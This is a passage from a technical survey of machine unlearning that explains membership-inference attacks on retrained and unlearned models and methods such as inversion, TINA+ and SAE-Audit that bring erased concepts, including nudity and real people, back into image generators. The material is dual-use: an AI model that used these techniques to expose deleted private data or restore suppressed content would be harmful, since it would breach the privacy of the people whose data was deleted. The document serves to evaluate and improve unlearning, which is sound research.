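Retraining from scratch without the target was much more effective, probably because it changes weights throughout the model and leaves no edit aimed at the target. The attack still reproduced a small fraction of the deleted texts. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports little separation between original and retrained models. However, an observer with both models can still look for passages that only the earlier one shows signs of having been trained on, and *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack on retrained models that uses the outputs of both.

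A retrained model meets the reference-model standard by definition, so that standard gives no protection against someone who also has the base model. The two models differ only through chance and the effects of the deleted data, which are what the observer is looking for. Deletions can also expose other people's data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen et al., 2026) proves that for some tasks, an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct nearly the whole dataset by requesting deletions, even if the service retrains perfectly each time.

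Refusals need a different remedy. Au and colleagues argue that varying the wording wouldn't help, because their attack detects refusals by meaning and combines evidence from many questions. Refusing more broadly makes the model less useful and may still leave a visible boundary. They suggest aiming for a model whose answers don't show whether a question falls inside the forgotten area. A model that invented plausible answers might come closer to this, but it would produce false statements about a real person.

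### Whether to publish the erasure list

If a developer publishes the list of erased concepts, attacks like TRACER reveal nothing new. Whether this removes the harm depends on which concepts are on the list.

Publishing what was erased does little harm when the concept is nudity or a well-known style, because users can already guess that a developer erased such things. With a public list, they can also check whether the erasure works. Attackers can use the same list to learn what to try to bring back, which Deng and colleagues count as one of the harms of target identification. This harm is smaller when the category is obvious anyway, as with the dangerous knowledge in WMDP, a public benchmark.

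Publishing the list would itself harm private individuals, because it would give everyone the names that an attacker would otherwise have to work to find. The same is true of a patient's link to a treatment. Publishing the names as ordinary hashes would not help much, because anyone could hash a list of likely names and look for matches, which is the same search through a vocabulary that TRACER carries out.

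A developer could make the list less informative by erasing more than people requested. If 5 of 100 erased names came from requests and the other 95 were decoys of the same kind, an attacker who identified all 100 would have a 5% chance of being right that any one of them came from a request. UCE can erase 100 artists with little loss of image quality, so decoys may be practical for styles, but the model would lose 95 artists that nobody asked to erase. Decoys would also have to resemble the real requests, since an attacker could easily pick out five private citizens among 95 celebrities.

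Erasing by a general rule would be simpler. If a provider removed every private individual it could find in the training data, a name on the list of erased names would show only that the person was in the data, not that they had asked for protection. Even that would reveal too much if the model were trained on a hospital's records.

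## Membership inference after unlearning

Membership inference is a way to test whether a model's training data included a particular record, such as a patient's file or a photograph.

### A test between two explanations

The observer gives the record to the model and obtains a score $s$, such as the model's confidence in the correct answer. A high score may mean that the model trained on the record, or just that the record is an easy one. The likelihood ratio compares these explanations:

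$$\Lambda(s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{in the set})}{p(s \mid \text{not in the set})}$$

A ratio of 10 means the score is ten times as likely if the record was in the set as if it was not. To estimate these two probabilities, the observer usually trains shadow models, which imitate the target model, on data the observer controls. The test labels a record a member if its ratio is above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test labels correctly, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. No other test using the same score has a higher true positive rate at the same false positive rate.

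Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for members and 0 for non-members. The likelihood ratio of members to non-members at score $s$ is $e^{s - 1/2}$. A threshold of $s = 1.64$ gives a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of only 26%, although the AUC is 0.76.

Even a much better test can be wrong most of the time if members are rare. Take 1,000 candidates, of whom 5 are members, and a test with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. It correctly identifies $5 \times 0.8 = 4$ members and wrongly accuses $995 \times 0.05 \approx 50$ other people, so the share of its accusations that are correct is

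$$\frac{4}{4 + 49.75} \approx 7\%$$

A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by $0.80/0.05 = 16$, but the starting odds are only 5 to 995. For half of the positive results to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.4%. Overall accuracy hides this problem, since a test that always returns a negative result is correct for 99.5% of these candidates.

### Trained on, or deliberately unlearned?

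After unlearning, there are two sets an observer might ask about, the original training set and the forget set.

| Example | In the original training data? | Deliberately unlearned? |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Yes | Yes |
| Retained | Yes | No |
| Unseen | No | No |

Many evaluations check only whether the unlearned model still responds to forgotten examples as it does to training data. A model can pass this check and still reveal what the developer removed. For example, gradient ascent can make a forgotten biography less probable than biographies the model has never seen. A test for unusually high probabilities will then classify the biography as unseen, but a test for unusually low probabilities will classify it as unlearned. Since developers normally unlearn only what they trained on, the second result also reveals that the biography was in the original training data.

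### Comparing the model before and after deletion

Suppose an image classifier has 95% confidence in the right label for two photographs, one from its training set and one it has never seen. The developer deletes the first photograph and retrains the classifier, whose confidence then drops to 70% on that photograph but stays at 94% on the other. An observer who sees both models can infer from the drop that the developer probably deleted the first photograph. Either model alone is weaker evidence, because the original is equally confident about both photographs and the retrained model's lower confidence might only mean that the first is harder to classify.

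In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) turned this into an attack that needs only the models' outputs. The attacker trains a shadow model, then trains new versions with some examples removed from the training data. A classifier learns to distinguish deleted examples from unseen ones using the models' outputs before and after deletion. On a decision tree that generalized well to new data, a standard membership attack on the original model had an AUC close to 0.5, about the same as guessing. The before-and-after attack reached 0.89. In 85% of cases, it made the attacker more confident about an example's membership than the standard attack did.

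The attack works even when the developer retrains from scratch, deletes several examples together, or adds new data during the same update. Showing users only the model's highest confidence value didn't stop the attack, but showing only the predicted label did.

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, measure the benefit of the second model with mutual information $I$, the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty. If $M$ is an example's membership and $s_o$ and $s_u$ are its scores from the original and unlearned models, the gain over the original model alone is

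$$I(M; s_o, s_u) - I(M; s_o) = I(M; s_u \mid s_o) \ge 0$$

An observer who makes the best use of both scores therefore never does worse than with one. The second score helps if, among examples with the same first score, members and non-members tend to get different second scores. Xue and colleagues use a simpler condition, that the change in the model's behaviour has a different distribution for members and non-members. Strictly, this doesn't guarantee that the second score helps, because the change might only repeat information already in the first score.

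### Finding one unlearned question among thousands

The main study of forget-set membership in language models is the preprint *FUMA* (Mou, Deepak and colleagues, 2025), named after its test, Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks. It covers 258 unlearned versions of Llama 2 7B. In most of them, the developer removed a single question and answer, about either one of TOFU's invented authors or a real public figure. The attacker sees a list of questions without their answers and must pick the one the developer unlearned.

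The table shows how often each attack on 101 of these models picked the right question from five candidates. In the easy version, the four wrong questions could be about anyone in the dataset, while in the hard version they were about the same person as the right one.

| Attack | Access | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 judges the model's answers | Outputs | 22.5 | 22.5 |
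| Highest loss on the question | Outputs with probabilities | 19.8 | 14.8 |
| Loss over several sampled answers | Outputs with probabilities | 22.7 | 20.7 |
| Largest gradient | Weights | 40.5 | 34.6 |
| Gradient in the adapter relative to other layers | Weights | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The black-box attacks barely beat guessing or did worse. These models usually gave plausible wrong answers, so they lacked the refusals that attackers can exploit in other unlearned models. Loss also depends on the question's difficulty, so a forgotten question can have a higher loss than before unlearning and still have a lower loss than an unrelated one.

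The gradient measures how steeply the loss changes as the weights change. Mou and colleagues suggest that unlearning raises the loss for one question but leaves it low for similar ones, creating a small bump with steep sides. The attacker can measure this steepness without knowing the loss before unlearning. An attacker who also has the base model can subtract its loss from the unlearned model's loss. In the easy version, this picks the right question 49.3% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the unlearned model's loss alone.

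The best attack relies on the developer's use of LoRA, which trains a set of added weights called an adapter. It divides the gradient in the adapter by the gradient in the model's other weights. With 1,000 candidates, it still picked the right question 98% of the time, while the loss-based attack never did. When the researchers had no list of candidates, they first ranked the people in the public-figure dataset, then ranked all the questions about the top three. This found the right question out of 2,878 in 27 of 30 models.

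The 99% accuracy has a narrower meaning than it may seem to have:

- Each list contained exactly one unlearned question, and the attack had to choose one. It never faced a model from which the developer had removed nothing, so the study gives no false positive rate for that case.
- The published abstract mentions four unlearning methods, but the researchers compared the four only to choose one. All 258 models use gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.
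- A developer could merge the adapter into the main weights before publishing the model, leaving no separate adapter to measure. Someone with the base model could still examine the difference in weights, but the study didn't test this or unlearning without an adapter.

The developer also trained heavily on the target, with 600 passes over one question and answer, but fewer passes would not have hidden the target. In a test on eight targets, the attack picked the right question at every checkpoint, starting at 100 passes, even though models at the early checkpoints often still gave the correct answer. One model still placed an author's birth in Brussels after 600 passes and switched to Montreal only after 700.

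### The risk to data that stays

Deleting one person's data can also make other people's data easier to detect. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, built an attack that sorts examples into forgotten, retained and unseen. It uses the model's probability for the correct label before unlearning, $P$, and after it, $P^-$. In a made-up case, the three kinds of example might look like this:

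| Example | $P$ | $P^-$ | $P - P^-$ | $P + P^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| Retained | 0.95 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 1.91 |
| Unseen | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 1.29 |

The difference identifies the forgotten example but hardly separates the other two. The sum does separate them. In real data the groups overlap, so the attacker trains a small neural network on shadow models to combine the two numbers.

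With three groups of equal size, random guessing would be right a third of the time. On an 18-layer image classifier, the attack was right between 56.9% and 95.6% of the time across five unlearning methods and three datasets. After full retraining, it was right 92.5% of the time on the TinyImageNet dataset but only 59.3% on CINIC-10.

Fu and colleagues applied a standard membership attack to the models before and after unlearning to see whether unlearning adds to the risk for retained data. The attack labelled a larger share of retained images as members after every unlearning method. For TinyImageNet with full retraining, the share rose from 72.3% to either 83.4% or 86.4% (the paper's two tables disagree). The attack that uses both models identified 94.6% of the retained images.

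However, these percentages count only correct detections. An attack that labelled every image a member would score 100%, so the rise could partly reflect a greater tendency to label images as members. But the researchers also found that the model's outputs for retained images moved further from its outputs for the other two groups, which suggests that the added risk is real. They attribute it to training fitting the remaining examples more closely once the forgotten ones are gone. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that many retained examples lost privacy after unlearning.

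Xue and colleagues describe how a user could learn about other people's data by querying a model before and after the company deletes the user's own data on request. They found that predictions for retained images tend to stay stable, because the model has memorized them, while predictions for unseen images shift more. Their attack transforms these changes so that they can take any real value, fits a normal distribution to each group's changes, and takes the likelihood ratio.

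The attack is much more accurate when the model has memorized more of its training data. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the three-way attack was right only 37.5% of the time when the models before and after unlearning both generalized well, which is close to guessing, and 53.4% of the time when they were heavily overfitted. On Pythia-70m, a small language model, it was right between 59.5% and 73.7% of the time. But that model was classifying texts, not writing them, and on one of the two datasets it had 99.2% accuracy on its training data and only 46.3% on new data. These results therefore don't show how vulnerable a large, well-trained text generator would be. The attack also performed worse when the forgotten examples were much rarer than the others, as they usually are in practice.

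### Average scores and weak tests

An attack's average accuracy can be close to chance even when the attack completely exposes a few people. For example, an attack that identifies 10 of 1,000 forgotten examples with certainty and guesses on the rest gets about 50.5% of them right. Example-level tests instead estimate a separate likelihood ratio for each example, using shadow models trained with and without it.

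*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to unlearning with a framework called RULI, which targets the most vulnerable examples. For each example, RULI measures privacy by testing whether the unlearned model's output reveals that the developer removed the example rather than never trained on it. It measures efficacy by testing whether the output comes from the unlearned model or from one retrained without the example, which applies the reference-model standard to one example at a time.

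The measured privacy risk also depends on which examples are tested. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual practice of removing randomly chosen data understates the risk to minority groups. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) reports that when highly vulnerable texts are planted in the training data, an auditor can still detect them with very high confidence after unlearning.

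Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, note that the most effective membership inference tests often take more computation than the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) omits these tests partly because the best ones can need hundreds of shadow models. It adds that existing attacks on language models' pretraining data do barely better than guessing, and that tests without shadow models overstate how well unlearning works.

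A weak test can therefore give false reassurance. If an attack has an AUC of 0.52 before unlearning and 0.51 afterwards, the second figure is almost no evidence of whether the developer removed the data. A low score is informative only if the same attack could detect the same examples before unlearning. Membership is easier to detect in fine-tuned models because developers often train them repeatedly on small datasets. JetBrains Research (2026) considers the membership risk in these models greatly underestimated and existing detection methods insufficient.

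A test can also check for the wrong thing. A classifier trained without cars may label a car as a truck, according to *Unlearning Isn’t Forgetting* (2026). An unlearned model that avoids the label "car" but doesn't favour "truck" as that classifier does will pass many standard tests, even though its errors distinguish it from a retrained model.

### Training images in diffusion models

Image generators see most of their pretraining images only a few times, so individual images are hard to detect. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, test for them by changing the caption. GPT-5 rewrites an image's caption in several ways, from small changes of wording to changes in the objects mentioned. The target model generates ten pictures for each version, and the test measures how closely the best matches resemble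 the original image. The researchers expect a model to associate a training image with its caption and similar wordings, so small changes should still produce something close to the image.

On four versions of Stable Diffusion, with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack had an AUC of about 0.66. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected 13.7% to 18.3% of the training images. Seven older attacks mostly scored close to 0.5, and the best reached 0.61, although some had access to the model's internal steps. If only five of 1,000 candidate images were members, even the 18.3% detection rate would give about one correct detection and 50 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the detections would be correct.

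Membership inference is more accurate when it combines evidence from several images. In tests of whether a whole set of images had been in the training data, the AUC rose above 0.95 for sets of 30. This is plausible, because combining 30 independent, normally distributed scores with an AUC of 0.66 each would give about 0.99. An artist could use such a test on a portfolio, as long as the developer had trained on either all of it or none of it.

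These modest results are more credible than some higher ones because the members and non-members come from matching distributions. Qi and colleagues criticize an earlier evaluation that took members from LAION, a collection of web images, and non-members from MS-COCO. The two datasets differ in the objects shown and the detail of the captions, so an attack can score highly by recognizing the dataset, without detecting anything the model memorized. Anyone who relied on such an attack outside the experiment would falsely accuse developers of using any image that resembles LAION's.

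For the three oldest versions of Stable Diffusion, the researchers used an existing benchmark with matched images. For version 3.5 and commercial models such as DALL·E 3, they compared LAION images with photographs published on Flickr after 1 January 2025. They filtered the two groups to make them similar and checked that a classifier could hardly tell them apart. This reduces the risk of distribution shift but doesn't rule out a difference that the classifier missed. For commercial models whose training data are secret, the researchers also assumed that the LAION images were members.

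Membership is much easier to detect after fine-tuning. Even at the noisiest step of Stable Diffusion's training, about 7% of an image's original strength remains, and the model learns to use it. *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker runs a public pretrained model in reverse to turn an image into starting noise that retains some of its content. The fine-tuned model then generates a picture from this noise, and the result is usually closer to the original if the image was in the fine-tuning set.

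This attack reached an AUC of 0.905 and detected 21.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Members and non-members came from the same datasets, so distribution shift probably doesn't explain the result. But if only five of 1,000 candidates were members, only about one in ten of the candidates it flagged would be a member.

### An image is not a concept

Neither of these attacks tests whether a model can still draw an erased concept. If a developer deletes one photograph of a church and retrains the model, a perfect membership test should no longer detect that photograph, but the model can still draw churches because it learned from thousands of others. Even if the developer removes every picture labelled "church", the model may still learn what a church looks like from unlabelled buildings in street scenes.

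A developer can stop a model from drawing a concept without removing the influence of the training images that depict it. UCE leaves most of the weights unchanged, so evidence that the model trained on a particular photograph may remain.

The edit could also make a membership test give the wrong result. After UCE, a caption containing "church" no longer produces an image of a church, so the attack by Qi and colleagues would probably measure little resemblance to the original photograph and wrongly classify it as absent from the training data. A starting-noise attack that depends less on the caption might still detect it. Neither study tested erased models, so this is a prediction. A test could also wrongly classify a deleted photograph as training data, because the model may reproduce something very like it after training on near-identical photographs taken from the same spot. A membership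 test that Deng and colleagues adapted to look for erased concepts did far worse than TRACER.

### What retraining and differential privacy guarantee

If a model is retrained from scratch without a deleted record, an observer who sees only the new model can't learn anything about the record from its earlier use in training, provided the retained data contain no copy of the record and don't otherwise depend on it. If a membership test still flags the record, the cause must be something else, such as similar retained examples or a difference between datasets. The guarantee doesn't hold against an observer who also has the original model, and it doesn't protect the retained data.

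Applied to training, differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the model in the first place. A training method $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Let $S$ be the models for which a membership test gives a positive result. The left side is then the true positive rate and the probability on the right is the false positive rate, so

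$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 2$ and a negligible $\delta$, a test with a false positive rate of 5% can detect at most 37% of members. With $\varepsilon = 5$, this limit exceeds 100%, and a similar inequality for negative results allows a true positive rate of up to 99.4%. The formal guarantee is then very weak, although actual attacks may detect far fewer members than it permits.

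Fu and colleagues measured the downsides of such protection on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using full retraining as the unlearning method. Guessing would again be right a third of the time.

| Defence | Three-way attack correct (%) | Classifier correct on new images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 68.0 |
| Showing only the predicted label | 53.3 | 68.0 |
| Dropout | 43.9 | 63.2 |
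| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 5$ | 34.6 | 49.8 |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon = 2$ | 33.7 | 47.0 |

The researchers considered dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, the best compromise, but it offers no guarantee. Differential privacy made the attack little better than guessing but lowered accuracy by 18 to 21 percentage points. Most of this loss occurred at $\varepsilon = 5$, where the attack was already close to guessing but the formal limit still allows nearly perfect detection.

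Differential privacy also protects a deleted record against an observer with both models. If the developer retrains without the record, only the original model depends on it, so the limit for that record stays at $\varepsilon$. A retained record influences both models, so its combined limit is $2\varepsilon$ if each training run is $\varepsilon$-private. Each further retraining on that record adds $\varepsilon$ for an observer who keeps all the versions.

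Differential privacy covers one record at a time, or a group of fixed size with a weaker limit. If one person contributed 100 records, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 2$ for each record becomes $\varepsilon = 200$ for the group, which is too weak to be useful. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) points out that deletion requests can cover hundreds of examples and vary in size, so differential privacy can't replace unlearning in every case.

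## Separating stored knowledge from information supplied by the test

A membership test looks for the influence of one record. To find out whether a model still contains an erased concept, testers more often use probes, which try to bring the concept back or detect it inside the model. A successful probe doesn't necessarily show that the model kept the concept. If a model with cats erased draws a cat, the cat may come from knowledge still stored in the model or from information the tester supplied, such as a photograph, activations copied from the base model, or the visible part of an image used for inpainting.

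### Running an image model backwards

Inversion runs a deterministic sampler in reverse, much as Lian and colleagues did in their membership attack. It finds starting noise from which the model will reproduce a given picture, and people use it to edit real photographs, including ones the model was never trained on.

Let $z_0$ be the compressed picture and $z_T$ the starting noise. Rearranging one denoising step gives

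$$z_t = a_t\, z_{t-1} + b_t\, \epsilon(z_t)$$

where the noise schedule fixes $a_t$ and $b_t$. Working back from the picture, the software has $z_{t-1}$ and needs $z_t$, but $z_t$ appears on both sides. The standard shortcut is to use the model's noise prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead. This adds a small error at every step, so more careful methods adjust $z_t$ until the two sides agree.

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) applied inversion to models from which concepts had been erased by nine different methods. They used pictures of six erased concepts, including churches, parachutes and nudity. The models reproduced the pictures closely, with a reported peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of at least 25 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of no more than about 6% of the brightness range.

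They also checked whether the starting noise was ordinary, since a model might reproduce a church only from noise that it would never receive in normal use. For noise made of $D$ independent, normally distributed numbers,

$$-\log p(z_T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z_T \rVert^2 + \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi$$

so the likelihood depends only on the length of $z_T$. Rusanovsky and colleagues measured how far the likelihoods for the target pictures were from those of true random noise, then divided by the same distance for unrelated photographs. A ratio of 1 means that the target's starting noise is no more unusual than that of other pictures. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD. Many ratios were close to those of the unedited model, and some were below 1.

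Rusanovsky and colleagues also found several very different starting points that produce the same picture, and they suggest that complete erasure may be intractable. However, they define memory as the ability to generate an image, whether it comes from training on the image or from generalization. A model never trained on images of parachutes might also have this ability.

### Reconstruction by a network that has learned nothing

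Rusanovsky and colleagues used captions as prompts during inversion, but an erased model may resist a caption that names the target. In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used an empty prompt and corrected the error at each step by optimization. They described successful reconstruction as "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists.

Their next paper, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), undermined that inference by running the same attack on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about any picture. They used 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift, and a classifier judged whether each reconstruction showed the target.

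| Inversion method, on a random network | Van Gogh recognized (%) | Taylor Swift recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion | 48 | 86 |
| TINA | 60 | 88 |
| TINA with a noisier starting point | 28 | 60 |
| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

These results make a TINA reconstruction weak evidence that an erased model still stores the concept. If a random network, which has no stored knowledge, produces a recognizable Taylor Swift 88% of the time, even a 100% success rate on an erased model would multiply the odds of stored knowledge by only $1/0.88 \approx 1.14$ per picture.

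Suppose a network always predicts zero noise. The inversion equation becomes $z_t = a_t z_{t-1}$, so each backward step only makes the picture fainter. With Stable Diffusion's schedule, the "starting noise" is a copy of the picture at about 7% of its original strength. Running the model forwards scales this copy back up and reproduces the picture perfectly, using only information the tester supplied and none from the network.

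The ratio used by Rusanovsky and colleagues would not detect this. In the simple case, target pictures and unrelated photographs both shrink to almost nothing, so both are about equally far from random noise and the ratio is close to 1.

### The correction in TINA+

TINA+ checks the energy of each intermediate image, meaning its squared length. Adding noise to the compressed picture in the normal way gives an expected energy of

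$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t \lVert z_0 \rVert^2 + (1 - \bar\alpha_t)\, D$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as noise replaces the picture. For Stable Diffusion, $D$ is 16,384, so the starting noise should have an energy of about 16,384 with a standard deviation of about 181. The faint copy in the simple case has an energy of less than 100, roughly 90 standard deviations too low.

The method adds a penalty whenever the energy is more than 10 standard deviations below the expected value. It also replaces the first tenth of the inversion with random noise added directly to the picture, because the earliest steps are numerically fragile. With that change alone, 60% of the Taylor Swift pictures were still recognizable on the random network, but none were once the penalty was added.

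Xiang and colleagues report that TINA+ had an average success rate of 91.7% for nudity on models erased by eight different methods, compared with 57.5% for the best attack that optimizes the prompt. For Van Gogh, the averages were 66.8% and 46.9%. After STEREO erased Taylor Swift from the model, all five prompt-based attacks failed every time, while TINA+ succeeded for 94% of the pictures.

These figures are much better evidence than the original TINA results, but a random network is a weak control because it can't draw anything. A reference model trained without Van Gogh could still draw fields, skies and thick paint. The natural next test, which Xiang and colleagues did not run, is whether such a model reconstructs Van Gogh's pictures as readily as the erased model does.

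For churches, TINA+ succeeded between 78% and 94% of the time after each of eight erasure methods, while the success of the best prompt-based attack ranged from 4% to 98%. TINA+'s narrower range could mean that all eight methods left a similar amount of knowledge behind, or that the supplied picture accounts for most of TINA+'s success. The picture is a harder way to explain the results for Elon Musk, where TINA+ succeeded 98% of the time after ESD but only 46% after STEREO. The model's weights clearly made a difference there, though STEREO could have damaged the model's ability to draw faces in general.

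Normal energy is also a weak requirement, because a mixture of ordinary noise and a faint copy of the picture can have exactly the right energy and still give the model information about the picture. Xiang and colleagues also found that the model's internal activations formed separate clusters for fish, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks, although the starting noises did not. But the noises came from pictures of those objects, so a reference model might show the same clusters.

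Similar caution applies to *M-ErasureBench*, which reports that erased concepts returned more than 90% of the time when testers with white-box access used inverted noise or learned embeddings. Its proposed defence finds the concept in the unfinished image and disturbs that area, reducing recovery by up to 40%. Since this defence doesn't remove anything from the weights, a lower recovery rate isn't evidence that the model stores less of the concept.

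### Adding a direction instead of a picture

SAE-Audit, the method in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), adds a fixed vector to the erased model's activations and tests whether the target reappears, without changing the model's weights or the prompt. The vector supplies much less information than a whole image would.

The method starts with matched prompts, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same sentence with "dog". Because the scene is the same, the difference between the base model's activations for the two prompts mostly reflects the animal. Each concept has 20 such pairs in five groups of scenes. Shi and colleagues used three groups to build the vector, one to choose its strength and one for the final test. They used the same random seeds throughout, so the final test had new scenes but no new seeds.

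They then train a sparse autoencoder on the base model's activations. This is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of at most 32 features from a large learned dictionary. For each feature, let $\mu_{\text{base}}$ and $\mu_{\text{erased}}$ be its average cat-minus-dog difference in the two models, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of that difference in the base model. Each feature gets the score

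$$V = \frac{|\mu_{\text{base}}|}{s}\,(1 - R), \qquad R = \frac{\mu_{\text{erased}}}{\mu_{\text{base}}}$$

with $R$ limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a feature averages 2.0 in the base model with a standard deviation of 0.5. If erasure lowers the average to 0.2, the feature scores $4 \times 0.9 = 3.6$. If the average is still 1.8, it scores only 0.4. High scores therefore go to features that reliably indicated cats before erasure but no longer do.

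Shi and colleagues take the top ten features at each of three places in the network and combine them, using their base-model values, into a vector $d$. During generation they replace each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d$$

at every position in the image and every denoising step. The control puts the same values on randomly chosen features. If the control brings the target back as often as the real vector does, the cause is the disturbance and not the cat features.

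The study covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough cases in which the base model drew the target and the erased model did not. The table shows the share of test pictures in which a detector recognized the target after the vector was added. Without the vector, the share was zero for every combination shown.

| Target and erasure method | Selected features | Random features |
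|---|---|---|
| Cat, UCE | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Cat, ESD-u | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Bicycle, UCE | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Bicycle, SDErasure | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Nudity, MACE | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Seurat's style, ESD-x | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Pikachu, UCE | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Monet's style, all six methods | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The results for the bicycle concept, erased with SDErasure, show why the control matters. In a test of only 16 pictures, the selected features restored a bicycle in 13 and random features did so in seven, so only the difference between the two supports a claim about bicycle features. Random features could restore bicycles because the erased model's pictures already scored 0.40 on average on the bicycle detector before any intervention, and 0.6 counted as a bicycle. A fairly arbitrary change was therefore enough to raise many of them above the threshold.

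The target returned in 40 of the 67 combinations by Shi and colleagues' criteria, which include a margin of at least 0.2 over random features. It returned in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles or copyrighted characters and logos. The total is probably too high, because the researchers tried two ways of choosing where to add the vector and reported the better result for each combination on the same test scenes. Alone, the two methods gave 22 and 37 recoveries. The researchers call these results exploratory.

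### What a recovered cat proves

The vector's advantage over random features shows that not just any disturbance would have produced a cat. But the vector itself may still have supplied the information about cats, because it comes from a model that can draw them and the random features contain no such information.

Shi and colleagues tested this by adding a cat vector to a model from which cats had been erased, then prompting it for dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 pictures, compared with three when they added random features, and half of the dogs disappeared. With prompts for trucks, the cat vector produced five cats and the random features none. The vector evidently works much like the missing word "cat", even when the prompt asks for something else.

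The vector is the same at every position in the image, so it can't specify where a cat's ears, eyes and legs go. In some failures, the erased model produced only part of the target, such as cat fur covering the whole picture. When it draws a complete cat, it must get the arrangement from its own weights. This suggests that UCE left intact most of what the model uses to draw cats, as we would expect from its design. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model trained on dogs and tigers but no cats might also assemble a cat from the same features.

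A detector can also count a concept as recovered when the image shows only some of its features. In the bicycle pictures after UCE, repeated bicycle frames filled the image and left no room for the person requested in the prompt. The vector also restored Seurat's dots more convincingly than his style. When Shi and colleagues added "a pointillist painting" to the detector's list of possible labels, the recovery rate after ESD-x fell from 0.94 to 0.19, while the rate for the base model's own Seurat pictures fell only from 0.88 to 0.75.

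Human ratings were more reassuring when the concept of a cat had been erased with UCE. Three raters judged 20 pictures per condition. By majority vote, 12 of the pictures made with the selected features showed a recognizable cat, compared with two of those made with random features. Ten showed both a cat and the requested scene, compared with one for random features.

A new test of the same combination gave a weaker result. Shi and colleagues fixed every setting in advance and generated 48 pictures of new scenes. The cat returned in seven pictures with the selected features and in none with random features, a difference below their own margin for calling a concept recovered. This test was harder because it kept every prompt, including those for which the base model failed. The base model produced a detectable cat in only 21 of the 48 pictures. On a newer image generator, FLUX.1-schnell, an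 erased breed of dog appeared in 11 of 48 pictures with the selected features, eight with random features and six with no intervention.

### What a failed recovery proves

Shi and colleagues recovered Monet's style in 88% of pictures after erasure by ESD-u when they used the average difference between the two sets of activations, without reducing it to a few features. The pictures had his brushwork but not his compositions. Monet's earlier score of 0.00 was due to the vector they had used, so it doesn't show that all six methods had removed his style.

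Whether Van Gogh's style returned after erasure with ESD-x also depended on the test. The sparse vector restored it in at most 12% of pictures. Copying the base model's activations into the erased model at three places at every step restored it in none. Training a new embedding on 25 example pictures, however, restored it every time. The researchers conclude that a null result is "never a certificate that the concept is gone".

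The results also depend on which features are chosen. The erased model usually draws a different picture from the base model, so some differences in activation may come from the picture rather than the edit. When Shi and colleagues gave both models the same half-finished images, only eight of the 30 selected features were the same as before. In another test at equal strength, features chosen by a different published rule restored cats in 21 of 48 pictures, while features chosen by their own rule restored cats in eight.

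The obvious control, adding the cat vector to a reference model trained without cats, is difficult because training from scratch produces different internal coordinates. A vector from the base model may not represent cats in the new one. A tester could avoid this problem by teaching a model a new concept, erasing it, and comparing the result with a copy saved before the teaching. All three versions would have closely related weights, and the earliest would be known not to contain the concept.

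### Residual knowledge in text models

In text models, testers can look for traces of a fact without making the model state it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compares what the activations of the base and unlearned models reveal about the forgotten data. Let $B$ and $E$ be those activations and let $Y$ be a label that depends on the data. Partial information decomposition splits the total information into four parts:

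$$I(Y; B, E) = I_{\text{shared}} + I_{\text{only } B} + I_{\text{only } E} + I_{\text{together}}$$

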